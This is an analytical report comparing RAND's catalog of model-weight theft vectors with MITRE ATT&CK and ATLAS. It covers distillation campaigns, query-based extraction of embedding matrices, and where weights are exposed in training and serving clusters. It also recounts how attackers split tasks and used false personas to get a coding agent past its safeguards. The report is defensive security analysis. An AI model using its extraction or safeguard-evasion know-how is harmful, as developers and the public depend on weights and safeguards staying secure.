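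Some invented numbers show how much a lack of known cases should count. Suppose that state attackers have used a certain method ten times, and that each operation had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that nobody outside has heard of any of them is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a method had been used in ten operations, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming public, there would be about a one-in-three chance of finding no public case. If each operation had a 90 percent chance of becoming public, as might be true of clumsy criminals, that chance would be one in ten billion.

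The same numbers show that silence is still some evidence. Suppose an analyst began by thinking it equally likely that states had used the method ten times and that they had never used it. After a thorough search without results, the analyst's probability that it was in use should fall from 50 percent to:

0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 1) ≈ 0.26

That drop is substantial, but not large enough to dismiss the method. For the clumsy criminals, the same calculation would bring the probability close to zero. It could therefore make sense to require stronger evidence for attacks that amateurs would use than for attacks that only states can carry out.

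The other argument for listing attacks early is that protection takes time to build. RAND wrote in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require investment to start immediately. A developer that waited for a public case would start building protection only after an attack had happened and been discovered, and its weights might be stolen well before the protection was ready.

ATT&CK can more often wait for a reported attack before listing a technique, because many organizations face the same attackers and one company's report lets thousands of others prepare. Only a few companies hold frontier weights, and none of them can recall a stolen copy. If a catalog of weight theft waits for a public case, that case might be the theft it was supposed to help prevent.

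### Entries that nobody can disprove

The problem with these arguments is that if secrecy explains why nobody has seen an attack, a continued lack of sightings cannot show that the entry was a mistake. In its feasibility scores, RAND sensibly disregarded expert opinions that direct evidence contradicted, such as a claim that some class of attacker could not carry out an attack when members of that class had already done so. Evidence of this kind can only raise a score, because one real case refutes a claim that attackers cannot do something, but it is hard to imagine what event would refute a claim that they probably can.

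The objection is weaker for attacks that people can test. A developer can hire a red team to try to get information off an isolated network, and researchers can try to recover a model's weights from its answers. Repeated failures by capable people would be a good reason to give an attack a lower score, though they would not prove it impossible. No such test is practical for a military takeover, or for a flaw that only an intelligence agency knows about.

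Experts may also make the same mistake. Several government specialists could have learned about an operation from the same briefing, in which case their testimony amounts to one report. RAND's scoring method could have spread errors as well as corrected them. The experts gave estimates, later saw tentative combined scores, and then discussed them in workshops. This allowed someone with direct knowledge to correct the others, which is valuable when so much of the evidence is secret, but it also makes their final agreement weaker evidence than if they had reached the same scores separately.

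Listing exotic attacks can also distract developers. A developer that has not yet protected its passwords should not be working on defending against laser attacks on chips. RAND addresses this well by tying protective measures to attacker classes, so a company that only has to withstand OC3 attackers can set aside eight of the 38 vectors. But this works only if the experts' scores are right.

Labels like those in ATLAS would address much of the criticism. RAND could keep its unproven vectors and mark each one as publicly documented, expected by experts, or reported in confidence. A security team could then treat a documented attack as an established danger and an expected one as a forecast to review every year or two. RAND must have had the information to label the vectors in 2024, since it needed a reason to include each one. Without labels, readers have to judge the strength of the evidence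 from the examples, which range from well-documented intrusions to allegations. RAND is open about this in its wording, writing for instance that some people have "hypothesized" a backdoor in a Russian cryptographic standard.

### Where RAND's experts agreed

The experts generally agreed more about attacks with more public evidence. They agreed most about ordinary digital attacks, which companies regularly investigate and write about. RAND observes that the disputed attacks were often ones that academics seldom study or that few attackers use.

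The experts also disagreed about attackers, and much more about OC4 and OC5 than about the three less capable classes. They disagreed more about how often attackers use each vector, and which attackers use it, than about whether the attacks are feasible. So expert opinion is least settled about the most capable states, where public evidence is also poorest and RAND has to rely on opinion most. The catalog may still be right about those states, but a developer preparing for an OC5 operation has much less reliable information than one preparing for an OC2 hacker.

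Most of the experts agreed that nobody knew much about how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Their views on extracting weights through queries ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND thought this uncertainty should itself worry anyone who wanted assurance that a system was secure, and called for more research.

The experts also increasingly agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve serious effort. Their concern extended beyond the human intelligence vectors, since an insider can also misuse a password, copy files to a personal device or let someone into a building. The two known leaks fit this concern fairly well, although the people responsible apparently worked outside the companies that trained the models.

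RAND's scores don't show most of these differences. Each score is a rough "center of mass" of expert opinion, rounded to a whole number. A 3 could mean that everyone thought an attack was moderately feasible, or that half the group thought it was easy and the other half thought it was nearly impossible. A developer could plan around the score in the first case, but in the second it would do better to find out why the experts disagreed. A published range for each vector would have let developers tell the two cases apart.

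### Zero-days in bulk and soldiers in a data center

RAND's evidence for direct access to zero-days at scale, one of its more extreme vectors, is strong on some points and indirect on others. RAND cites China's legal requirement to report new flaws to the state first, and says the state reportedly uses this information for attacks. It also cites press coverage of the Vault 7 leak, which described CIA zero-days for phones, operating systems, routers and browsers. In the United States, a formal process decides whether the government discloses a flaw or keeps it for its own use.

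This evidence makes it very likely that some states have large collections of zero-days, but it includes no known case of a state using dozens of them against one target, the situation that worries RAND. Public records would probably not show such a case even if it had occurred. Since 2014, Google has counted an average of about 30 zero-days a year that attackers were caught using worldwide. The attacker in RAND's example has 50, more than the whole world usually detects in a year.

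Under MITRE's rules, a compiler could list the purchase or theft of information about flaws, and every documented use of a flaw. ATT&CK has techniques for both. The size of the collection would not be an entry, because it is not something an attacker does. MITRE might also exclude the Vault 7 material, because it does not accept leaked information as a basis for its threat intelligence. On a scale like that of ATLAS, having the collection might count as Realized, but using it all against one AI developer would be only Feasible. RAND combines both in one vector, so a single label would be misleading.

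Military takeover has a clear real case, even though it seems the more speculative vector. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers to break into data centers across the country. According to RAND, they held employees who resisted at gunpoint. This case satisfies RAND's first ground for listing an attack without relying on expert opinion.

But the case differs from a theft of weights. The soldiers were acting in their own country, where they were taking power and had little reason to fear retaliation. Holding the building also wouldn't guarantee a usable copy of encrypted weights, since staff might have time to shut down the machines and the keys might be somewhere else. RAND suggests that foreign militaries could attack data centers if particular models became important enough to national security, and compares this with the attack on a nuclear power plant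 in Ukraine, but it expects such an attack to be enormously costly. The coup is good evidence that an army can seize a data center, but much weaker evidence that one would do so to steal a model.

ATT&CK does not cover armed seizure because MITRE designed it to describe how adversaries operate in computer networks, so even a hundred documented raids would not justify an entry. The two lists also differ on zero-days at scale, partly because RAND is willing to draw conclusions from laws, leaks and testimony. Anyone using one list to check the other has to ask whether an entry is missing because of the list's scope or because of the evidence it requires, since more evidence can only help with the latter.

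### How AI-run attacks entered ATT&CK in 2026

MITRE's treatment of attacks carried out with AI shows how quickly a list based on observation can be updated. In September 2025, a group that MITRE describes as probably linked to China manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into attacking about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The group divided its attacks into small tasks and used false personas to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic published an account in November. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* was in ATT&CK by version 19, released on April 28, 2026, about seven months after the attack and five months after Anthropic's report.

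That is fast compared with the years a state operation may stay hidden. It was possible because the attackers used a commercial service owned by Anthropic, which could watch them and chose to publish. If they had run a model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had nothing to report. Every technique in the entry cites Anthropic's account, so readers can trace the evidence but have few ways to check it independently.

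MITRE added other AI-related entries in a similar way. In March 2026 it created *Query Public AI Services*, which covers attackers who use chatbots to research their targets, including to find damaging information they could use for extortion. MITRE cites two groups as evidence. APT42 used language models to search for official email addresses and study possible business partners, and Kimsuky used them to identify think tanks and experts for targeted phishing. MITRE's *Generate Content* covers the text, images, audio and video that attackers prepare to deceive people, whether or not AI produced them. According to MITRE, version 20 in October added a campaign about an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and more techniques that involve AI.

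RAND was able to warn earlier. Its 2024 report said that language models were already automating targeted phishing, which would probably be one of the first attacks to benefit from AI. MITRE's later entries name groups and describe what they did, which an analyst needs to recognize the behavior. The early forecast would have been more useful to a company deciding in 2024 whether to replace its login system.

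Even after an attack has been observed, a catalog must decide what to record about it. MITRE divides the September 2025 campaign into 26 techniques and sub-techniques, such as scanning for flaws, collecting passwords and copying data from databases. Only one, Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence, has AI in its name. A reader who saw only this list could take the campaign for a conventional intrusion by a team of people.

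Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found the same difficulty on a larger scale. They work at Anthropic and studied 832 of the company's banned accounts, choosing ones with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted into its existing categories. But the group behind the September campaign, which received the maximum of 100 on their risk scale, had used only 30 techniques by their count, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The group stood out because its AI agent carried out many stages of an attack in sequence and decided what to do next, with little human involvement. ATT&CK had no identifier for that when they wrote in June 2026, and they said Anthropic was discussing possible changes with MITRE.

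MITRE's ATLAS has an entry for at least one related behavior, *Generate Malicious Commands*, in which attackers have a language model write commands during an attack so that the commands keep changing and are harder to recognize. The hacking group APT28 did this with the LAMEHUG malware, using a model hosted on Hugging Face.

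## How MITRE ATLAS treats the theft of a model

MITRE built ATLAS for attacks on AI systems and linked it to ATT&CK. If the two databases together covered weight theft well, developers might not need a separate catalog like RAND's. ATLAS has several entries on theft, but the most important one for weight files is two sentences long, and another has almost the same name as a different attack in RAND's catalog.

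### The structure ATLAS shares with ATT&CK

MITRE's data file for the July 2026 release of ATLAS lists 16 tactics. Fourteen of them have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the file gives the counterpart's ATT&CK number. The definitions mostly follow ATT&CK's, with an AI system as the target. In Collection, for example, the adversary gathers AI artifacts such as models and datasets, often from model repositories. Lateral Movement, which MITRE added in October 2025, covers moving toward training pipelines and the registries where a company tracks its models.

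The other two tactics are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every way of gaining access to a model, from complete knowledge of its internals to using a product that contains it. In AI Attack Staging, the adversary prepares an attack on a particular model, for instance by poisoning it or by training a substitute to practice on. Adversaries can do some of this work on their own computers, where the target can do little to stop them. ATT&CK has no such tactics because it describes intrusions into computers and networks, which usually contain no model to deceive.

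Many ATLAS techniques also carry ATT&CK numbers. Exploit Public-Facing Application, for instance, refers to the ATT&CK technique of the same name. An analyst can therefore move directly between the two databases, whereas a user of RAND's catalog has to draw up a mapping first.

The links from ATLAS to ATT&CK need upkeep, even though MITRE maintains both. The July ATLAS file still has a Defense Evasion tactic that points to TA0005, which ATT&CK has called Stealth since April. The mismatch does little harm, because ATLAS defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which is a kind of stealth. But ATLAS has no link to ATT&CK's new Defense Impairment tactic, so an analyst has to know to look for it there.

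### Growth toward AI agents

Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns AI agents, models that can use tools and act with little supervision. Zenity, which sells security for such agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques, which MITRE released in 2025. Four change how an agent behaves, for instance by planting instructions in its memory. Four cover finding out what an agent can do and what triggers it, two cover stealing credentials, and four cover taking data through the agent, for instance by having it send confidential information in an email that looks legitimate.

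None of the 14 concerns a model's weights, although some could help a weight thief indirectly. For example, an agent's configuration may contain credentials for other services, possibly including the storage where a developer keeps its weights.

Cunningham and Dotter report that a joint project between MITRE and industry had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS by April 2026, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. The 16 organizations they thank include banks, security vendors, a hospital company and Microsoft. Most of them use AI systems rather than train frontier models, which may explain why so many additions concern what can go wrong with an AI system inside an ordinary company.

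MITRE has also used ATLAS to study real incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). The team matched the attackers' behavior to ATLAS techniques, mapped the sequence of steps and identified the choke points. The same method would suit a theft of weights, but it requires a public case.

### The entries that bear on theft

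Six ATLAS entries deal with stealing a model or something close to it.

| ATLAS entry | What the adversary does | Purpose given in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI Artifact Collection | Gathers models, datasets and records of a model's use | Taking them out, or preparing an attack |
| Full AI Model Access | Gains complete knowledge of the architecture and weights | Preparing and testing attacks offline |
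| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Takes AI artifacts out by conventional hacking | The adversary's goals in general |
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Gets private information out by querying the model | Learning about the training data, or copying the model |
| Extract AI Model | Trains an imitation on the model's answers | Avoiding the owner's fees |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Steals AI artifacts | Free use of the model, at the owner's expense |

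MITRE treats a stolen copy of a model mainly as a means of attacking the original, while RAND treats getting the copy as the attacker's aim. Under Full AI Model Access, an adversary may take a copy to craft deceptive inputs and test them where nobody is watching. That makes sense for a model such as a bank's fraud detector, since a criminal with a copy could work out which transactions it would let through. But someone who steals a frontier language model probably wants to run it.

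The ATLAS entry AI Intellectual Property Theft comes closer to RAND's subject. It covers an adversary who has stolen a model and can use it without paying the owner, and MITRE describes the result as economic harm to the victim. RAND is also worried about harm to the public. ATLAS has a separate entry for harm to society, but the theft entry does not refer to it.

Exfiltration via Cyber Means is the ATLAS technique that would normally cover a weight file leaving a network. Its entry describes adversaries who remove AI artifacts or other information "via traditional cyber means" and refers readers to ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic. The technique has no sub-techniques, whereas Cost Harvesting, which covers running up a victim's computing bill, gained three in March 2026.

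Keeping the entry short makes sense, because a file leaves a network in much the same way whether it contains weights or customer records, and MITRE would otherwise have to maintain the same material twice. But the reader then gets advice written for data in general, which doesn't cover the size of the weights, how far a thief could compress them, or the keys that protect them. For example, MITRE mentions that adversaries may limit the size of their transmissions. A thief who sent a terabyte in 10-megabyte pieces would need 100,000 transfers, so this technique works much less well for weights than for a folder of documents.

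MITRE labels five of the six entries Realized, its highest grade of evidence, but the sixth, Full AI Model Access, is labeled only Demonstrated. This may mean the real thefts MITRE knows of involved datasets or imitations rather than complete models.

### Extraction and distillation

An attacker who can only query a model might try to copy it by working out some or all of its weights from the answers, which RAND calls model extraction, or by training a second model to imitate the answers, which RAND calls model distillation. Complete extraction would give the attacker the original model, while distillation produces a model that behaves similarly but has its own weights.

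The ATLAS entry Extract AI Model describes distillation, in which an adversary collects a model's answers into a dataset and trains a separate model on them. It is one of three sub-techniques that MITRE lists under Exfiltration via AI Inference API, none of which describes recovering weights. The other two are finding out whether a particular record was in the training data and reconstructing that data.

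Counterfit, an open-source tool from Microsoft that RAND cites as an example of both attacks, adds a third set of names.

| What the attacker obtains | RAND | ATLAS | Counterfit, according to RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, or part of them | Model extraction | No separate entry | Model inversion |
| A new model that imitates the original | Model distillation | Extract AI Model | Functional extraction |
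| Reconstructed training data | Outside RAND's scope | Invert AI Model | Not mentioned |

RAND doesn't use the term "extraction" entirely consistently either. Under distillation, it cites a study as showing that "model extraction attacks" are feasible, but that study uses "extraction" to mean copying what a model does. Anyone comparing the lists therefore has to read the definitions as well as the names. A company director who knew the term from RAND and saw that MITRE labels Extract AI Model as Realized would wrongly conclude that attackers had already pulled a model's weights out through its public interface.

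### How much a model's answers reveal about its weights

RAND's best evidence for extraction is that researchers recovered the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through the ordinary customer API. An embedding matrix contains a list of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. A language model uses such a matrix at its output end to turn the result of the earlier layers into a score for every possible next token.

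Some linear algebra explains why this part of a model is exposed. Let *h* be the result of the earlier layers, a list of *d* numbers, and let *W* be the output matrix, with one row for each token. Leaving aside small refinements, the scores are:

*z* = *W* *h*

Whatever the question, *z* is a combination of the *d* columns of *W*. The scores therefore cannot vary freely, even though there may be 100,000 of them. An attacker who collects somewhat more than *d* lists of scores can count how many independent directions they have. That count reveals *d*, which engineers call the width of the model, and the directions themselves nearly reveal *W*. What remains unknown is a *d* × *d* matrix *G*, because

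*W* *h* = (*W* *G*)(*G*⁻¹ *h*)

gives the same scores for any *G* that has an inverse.

For an invented model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, the attacker would need a little over 10,000 lists of scores and would recover a billion numbers, or 0.1 percent of the model, up to the unknown *G*. The shortcut doesn't work on the rest of the model, because the earlier layers include steps that are not simple multiplications. So the result is good evidence that a model's answers leak something about its weights, but it does little to show that anyone could recover a whole frontier model this way.

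This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so widely about extraction. Those who called it very easy may have been thinking of one layer, and those who called it obviously infeasible may have been thinking of the entire model, in which case both could be right. RAND asks whether a portion of the weights would be useful to an attacker. One layer would not be enough to run the model, but it would reveal the model's width, which some developers keep secret.

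RAND also points out that the sheer number of weights makes complete extraction difficult, especially without being caught. A rough calculation shows how difficult. If the attacker sees only the text of the answers, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. An answer of 1,000 tokens then carries at most 16,600 bits, and a terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion:

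8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 16,600 ≈ 480 million answers

If the weights could be compressed by a factor of 16, the minimum would still be about 30 million. The true figure would be far higher, because ordinary text is much more predictable than assumed here and most of its content has little to do with any particular weight. An interface that also reports the scores reveals more per answer.

RAND's example from outside AI has the same limitation, because it involves stealing a key, which is tiny compared with a set of weights. COMP-128-1, an algorithm used in GSM mobile phones, was supposed to keep its key secret, but attackers could recover the key by using the algorithm repeatedly. This is a warning to AI developers, whose models were never designed to resist such an attack.

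### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The evidence for distillation is much stronger. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three targeted skills such as reasoning, coding and tool use.

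DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produced training material for a reasoning model. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

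By the calculation above, sixteen million exchanges are far too few to contain a frontier model's weights, unless the answers were very long. Distillation can work with so few because the attacking company already has a model that can write and reason, and needs examples only of what the stronger model does better.

A single request in such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The campaign becomes visible when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The companies reached Claude through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in requests from unrelated customers.

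In September 2026, OpenAI also disclosed a campaign against its models. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators sought protected reasoning, the model's internal record of working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from the final answer. They manipulated exchanges with the model to obtain it, and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. A security team looking for the intrusions that ATT&CK describes could have missed this, since nobody had entered the network.

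That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic accused. They accuse all six of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of their AI development rather than a supplement to it.

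Separate reports from two developers and the government leave little doubt that large-scale distillation took place. It is harder for outsiders to judge who did it and how much they gained. Anthropic says it based its attributions on network addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and in some cases reports from other companies, but readers cannot check most of this. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence to link parts of the campaign it reported to people associated with Moonshot. Both developers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

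Some details in the government's advisory also look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude also seem too few to be the core of a development strategy, though Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own models.

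In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. A campaign the size of MiniMax's would still get 1.3 million exchanges after a 90 percent cut, but only 130,000 after a 99 percent cut, which is slightly less than DeepSeek obtained. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

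RAND includes distillation as a form of mimicry. Distillation and weight theft share one danger, since Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack the original's safeguards. But they require different defenses. Encrypting the weights doesn't stop a distiller, who never touches them. A thief who has broken into a server can still take the weights even if the company bans suspicious accounts. A distiller also needs the chips and engineers to train a model, and typically ends up with one weaker than the original. A company that reported progress against "model extraction" without saying which attack it meant could mislead readers about how safe its weights were.

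### Whether ATLAS and ATT&CK are enough together

The case for relying on the two MITRE databases, ATLAS and ATT&CK, is strongest when the thief is an outsider who breaks in over a network. The thief might send a deceptive email, log in with a stolen password, move to the registry where the developer tracks its models, copy the weight files and send them out. Each step has an entry in at least one of the databases. They also cover exploring the network and hiding from its defenders, for which RAND lists no attack vectors.

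ATLAS also improves the match with RAND's AI-specific category, which is only partial with ATT&CK alone.

| RAND's AI-specific vector | Nearest ATLAS entry |
|---|---|
| Existing vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack | Exploit Public-Facing Application, if the software faces the internet |
| Intentional supply chain compromise | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | LLM Prompt Injection |
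| Model extraction | Exfiltration via AI Inference API, in general terms |
| Model distillation | Extract AI Model |

If this category now counts as a close match, 16 of RAND's 38 vectors are in closely matched categories, up from 11. A developer that used only the MITRE databases would also get technique numbers, frequent updates and links between the two databases, without having to maintain a third list.

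Critics of this idea can argue that ATLAS centers on the misuse and manipulation of models. Its level of detail supports them, since Manipulate AI Model has four sub-techniques, one of them added in July 2026, while the entry for taking weight files out of a network has none. Attacks that RAND left out, such as poisoning a model's training data, also make up a large part of ATLAS.

Several of the agent techniques in ATLAS are about stealing documents and passwords, so the criticism goes too far if it means that MITRE neglects theft. ATLAS is mostly about AI systems in everyday use, where thieves want the data that a system can reach. They usually treat the model as a way to get that data or as something to deceive, and only occasionally want to steal the model itself.

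The larger problem is that neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS has techniques for bribing an employee or storming a data center. The ATLAS entry called Physical Environment Access is about tampering with the data a model receives from its surroundings. Neither database has a direct equivalent of RAND's warnings about weaknesses such as a forgotten copy of the weights. Together, they are therefore enough for planning against a remote intruder or a distiller, but not against a state that can also use recruits and physical access.

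A weight-theft catalog could cite ATLAS and ATT&CK technique numbers where suitable techniques exist and write new entries only for the rest, which would leave much less to maintain than describing every attack from scratch. But someone would still have to pick out the techniques that matter for weights from the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, plus those in ATLAS, and that selection would itself be a catalog of weight theft.

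## Training and serving clusters as targets

Developers train and serve frontier models on clusters, which are groups of connected servers working on the same task. Serving a model means running it to answer requests. Each server contains several accelerators, usually GPUs, which do most of the calculation. A thief who breaks in over a network will usually end up in one of these clusters or in the storage attached to it. Neither RAND nor MITRE orders its list by the route that weights take through a cluster, so a developer first has to work out who can read the weights at each point.

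### Where the weights are and who can read them

During training, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model that lets engineers resume the run after a machine fails. A checkpoint usually contains more than the weights. Adam, a common training method, also keeps two running averages for every weight. For an invented model with a trillion weights, if each of these three numbers takes four bytes, a checkpoint comes to:

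1 trillion × 3 × 4 bytes = 12 terabytes

A thief who only wants to run the model can leave out the averages and round the weights to two bytes each, reducing the theft to 2 terabytes. A defender who used the checkpoint's size to estimate how long a theft would take would overestimate the time by a factor of six, and by more if the thief compressed the weights further.

A training run that saves one checkpoint a day for three months produces about 90, and the last few may be nearly as capable as the finished model. The account that runs the training job can read them, and so can storage administrators, backup software and any researcher who has permission to test the model or resume its training. RAND cites an attack on Uber, which kept backups of user data in a less secure environment outside its main service. It also cites several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying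 the data.

Clusters usually keep checkpoints on shared storage because any machine may need to load them. If the machines running small experiments share storage with those training the flagship model, file permissions may be all that stops an intruder on the experiment machines from reading the flagship model's weights.

To use the weights, a server loads them into accelerator memory. The invented model takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If each accelerator has 100 gigabytes of memory, the model needs at least 20 of them, and each holds about a twentieth of the weights. Each share is readable by the program running the model, the driver (the software that operates the chip) and, normally, anyone with full control of the server.

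Encrypting the stored file does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the chip must calculate with the unencrypted values. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data from the rest of the machine while a program uses it, would reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

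The network between accelerators may also carry weights, depending on how engineers divide the work. In some arrangements each accelerator keeps its own part of the model and sends the others only intermediate results, while in others the accelerators exchange pieces of the model as needed, so the entire set of weights crosses the network repeatedly. Anyone who controls the network adapters or switches can read this traffic unless the cluster encrypts it. For speed, adapters often move data directly between the memories of two machines without involving either operating system, so monitoring software in the operating system may detect little of it.

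A finished model usually has an entry in a model registry, which records each model's versions and where their files are stored. Evaluation teams and deployment software need access to the registry. A thief could use it to find which of many similar files is worth taking. An inference server loads the version chosen for deployment and answers requests. A popular model runs on many groups of accelerators at once, each with a full copy of the weights. Customers cannot read those copies, but they send text to a program that has read access to them.

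Two other parts of a cluster, the job scheduler and the management controllers, can give an intruder access to the weights even if they don't store them. The job scheduler decides which programs run on which machines, so an intruder who controls it may be able to start a job with permission to read the weights. A management controller is a small, separate computer inside a server that lets administrators restart the server or replace its software remotely, even when the main operating system is off. An intruder who controls one could replace the software that protects the server.

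### RAND's five environments

RAND considered five environments where a developer must protect a model. The middle column below gives RAND's descriptions, and the last column is based on how such environments usually work.

| Environment | What happens there | Who comes closest to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The developer trains the model | Training engineers, storage and cluster administrators |
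| Research | Researchers work with trained large models, for example by fine-tuning them | Researchers who need to examine or change the weights |
| Internal deployment | The developer uses its own model | Operations staff; other employees through internal tools |
| Public API deployment | The model answers customers, reports how likely it considered each token, and undergoes fine-tuning for customers | Operations staff; customers only through their requests and training data |
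| On-premises deployment | Another organization runs the model independently | That organization's administrators and staff |

A security measure can be easy in one environment and impractical in another. A developer could cut a training cluster off from the internet for most purposes, but a public service has to stay online. Research is harder to secure because, while most users need only a model's answers and can be kept away from the weights, researchers studying its internals may need much more direct access.

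On-premises deployment depends on another organization's security, so weights may leak without anyone breaching the developer's own servers. The Mistral leak, for example, apparently came from a customer's employee.

RAND does not sort its 38 attack vectors by environment, so developers using the list have to do so themselves. A flaw in an inference server matters most where customers can send it requests, while forgotten copies of the weights are more likely in training and research environments. RAND warns that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights, and that a less secure copy is enough for a theft even if the rest of the system is well protected. A company could therefore secure its public service and still lose the model from a researcher's folder.

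### What ATT&CK covers in clouds and containers

Many clusters run their programs in containers, which package each program with the files it needs and separate it from other programs on the same machine. ATT&CK's matrix for containers and the systems that manage them, such as Kubernetes, draws heavily on an earlier matrix by Microsoft. Microsoft's *The evolution of a matrix* (2021) shows how MITRE translated the earlier entries into its own techniques. For example, starting a new container became Deploy Container, and two ways of using a container's access to the host machine's files became Escape to Host.

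The container matrix in version 19 had 38 entries under ten tactics, counting a technique once for each tactic it appears under. (RAND's total is also 38, but that is a coincidence.) The matrix had no column for Collection or Exfiltration, the tactics for gathering data and taking it out. MITRE's separate matrix for rented cloud infrastructure had both. In an edition from before the April 2026 split of Defense Evasion, that matrix listed four techniques under Collection and two under Exfiltration.

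Thieves can still take data from containers, but the missing columns mean that an analyst has to combine several platforms to describe a single theft. Suppose an intruder finds an open console for managing a Kubernetes cluster. According to RAND, hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, once left such consoles reachable over the internet without a password. The intruder might then use the technique MITRE calls *Deploy Container*, placing a container with extra permissions on a chosen machine to break out and reach the other containers there. *Escape to Host* covers the breakout, which can also let the intruder keep access or move elsewhere in the cluster.

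To classify the taking of the data, an analyst has to look outside the container matrix. MITRE's *Data from Local System* (2017) includes searching file systems and the memory of running programs. It applies to Linux, Windows and several other platforms, but not to containers or cloud infrastructure. If the weights are in cloud storage, MITRE's *Data from Cloud Storage* fits better. It covers storage that a company has made public by mistake, and credentials that intruders find in source code or logs.

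| Part of the cluster | Nearest ATT&CK technique | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in cloud storage | Data from Cloud Storage | Well |
| Checkpoints on the cluster's own file system | Data from Local System | Well, under Linux |
| Job scheduler | Deploy Container; Container Orchestration Job | Well for Kubernetes, less well for other schedulers |
| Model registry | Data from Information Repositories | In general terms |
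| Inference server | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Well for the break-in |
| Accelerator memory | Data from Local System | Loosely |
| Network between accelerators | Network Sniffing | In general terms |
| Management controller | Techniques for malicious firmware | In general terms |

ATT&CK is least useful for the last three rows. Before version 19, MITRE sorted its Enterprise techniques under 11 platforms, including Linux, cloud infrastructure, network devices and containers, but none for accelerators, accelerator networks or management controllers. MITRE announced no such platform in its summaries of versions 19 and 20. This is good evidence that these parts have no platform of their own, but weaker evidence that no technique mentions them, since MITRE could describe an attack on a GPU under Linux. For instance, MITRE defines Data from Local System to include the memory of running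 programs, but doesn't specify whether that includes accelerator memory.

MITRE's preference for observed attacks may explain some of these gaps. Microsoft says that MITRE left out several entries from the earlier matrix because they came from research, not necessarily from active attacks. One was corrupting the service that Kubernetes programs use to find one another. A data leak from GPU memory that has only been shown in a laboratory may therefore be left out of ATT&CK, however serious it is.

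How much the gaps matter depends on what else the intruder can reach. An intruder with full control of a server may not need to read accelerator memory, because the server can probably read the file it loaded the weights from. Accelerator memory matters more if that file is encrypted and the key is well protected, or if two customers share one chip. A management controller also matters more than its vague match suggests, because software in the server's operating system may be unable to observe it.

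MITRE's ATLAS lists some of the places attackers target, but not the hardware. It lists model repositories, container registries and cloud storage as common targets for collecting AI artifacts. For movement inside a network, it lists experiment trackers, which record the settings and results of training runs, and notebooks, the interactive documents in which researchers write and run code. A developer could check these places for copies of the weights and for passwords that give access to them.

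### Known weaknesses along the route

RAND's AI-specific examples include flaws at several of these points. The last column of the table gives the position in RAND's 2024 report.

| Software or flaw | Where it belongs in a cluster | Effect | Use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Distributes AI work over many machines | Access to models, sensitive data and computing power | Yes |
| LeftoverLocals | Accelerator memory | One program could read another's data | None reported |
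| ShellTorch, in TorchServe | Inference server | An outsider could run code on the server | None reported |
| Four critical flaws in MLflow | Experiment tracker and model registry | RAND gives no details | None reported |
| Flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers | Library for loading and running models | An outsider could run code | None reported |

The attacks on Ray are the strongest evidence that these clusters are targets. Attackers used Ray's flaws to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power for cryptocurrency mining. RAND does not report that anyone copied a frontier model this way. Some of the intruders may never have looked for weights, since mining needs only the chips, but a thief who wanted weights could have used the same access.

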